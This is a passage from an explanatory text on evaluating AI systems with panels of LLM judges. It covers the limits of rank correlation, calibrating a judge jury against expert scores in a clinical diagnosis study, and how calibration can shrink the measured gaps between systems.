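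### What a rank correlation can show

Many studies support a panel by showing that its ranking of systems resembles a human ranking. Kendall's tau, a common measure of this resemblance, is the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

In Verga and colleagues' comparison of nine chatbots, described earlier, the panel agreed with the human ranking on only two more of the 36 pairs than GPT-4 did (a tau of 0.778 versus 0.667). GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people ranked it fourth. That one mistake reverses two pairs, so it could account for the whole difference.

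With nine systems, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.43 to 0.92 for the panel and 0.22 to 0.88 for GPT-4, so neither value is precise. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, because the panel and GPT-4 ranked the same systems. The panel's scores also had overlapping intervals for seven of the 36 pairs of systems.

A high tau can come mostly from easy comparisons. For example, nine systems might fall into three groups of three, with large gaps between the groups. A judge that always separates the groups but orders the systems within each group at random gets an average tau of 0.75, even though it can't distinguish similar systems. A team choosing between two leading models needs to know how often the panel orders close pairs correctly. The team should also report how far each system's score is from the human score.

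### A clinical jury calibrated on 300 expert scores

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of LLM judges for a task too large for experts alone. The study tested ten models on 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each case, a pair of specialists wrote a reference diagnosis and scored one randomly chosen model diagnosis from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The panel, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, then scored all the models' diagnoses and those of the ward doctors.

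The jury was about one point stricter than the experts on average. The researchers corrected this using 300 expert scores of model diagnoses and 30 expert scores of ward diagnoses. For each judge and quality, they used isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected expert score and never falls as the judge's score rises.

Calibration also shrank the differences between systems. On a combined score, GPT-5.1 led the ward doctors by 3.35 to 2.50 before calibration and by 4.01 to 3.57 afterwards. The researchers report that the variation from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%, and attribute this to the scale's upper limit of 5.

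Some of the shrinkage may come from the method. If a team calibrates the earlier judge, with its 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, on answers that are right half the time, 82% of the answers it passes are correct, as are 11% of those it fails. The judge passes 62% of System B's answers, so applying these rates gives System B a score of 0.62 × 82% + 0.38 × 11% = 55%, while a system truly at 50% stays at 50%. The true 10-point gap becomes 5 points, smaller than the 7 points without correction. Lee and colleagues show that this type of correction is biased when the systems being scored are right more or less often than the calibration sample.

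The main conclusions didn't depend on having three judges, since each judge separately placed GPT-5.1 first and the ward doctors last. Rouillard and colleagues, who describe the jury in more detail, compared the jury's ranking of eight systems with the experts' ranking. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after. Each judge alone had a tau of at least 0.86 before calibration, but with eight systems, the difference from the jury is only about one of the 28 pairs of systems.

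The jury also did not beat its best member, o3, on dangerous errors. Among diagnoses that the experts considered risky, the jury rated 4.2% (about four cases) as at least three points safer than the experts had, compared with 3.2% (about three cases) for o3 alone. Other specialists who rescored a sample of 30 diagnoses had a rate of 16.7%, also based on very few cases.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), another clinical jury, made up of ten models, checked whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. Its combined verdict had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority verdict of seven physicians, substantially higher than any single model's. That result concerns individual facts, so a team that wanted to rank systems with the jury would still have to check whether its errors were similar for each system.

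The most useful comparison for the Johannesburg study would be between the jury and o3 alone, with both calibrated on the same 330 expert scores. If the jury gave narrower intervals for the systems' scores, the other two judges would be worth their cost.
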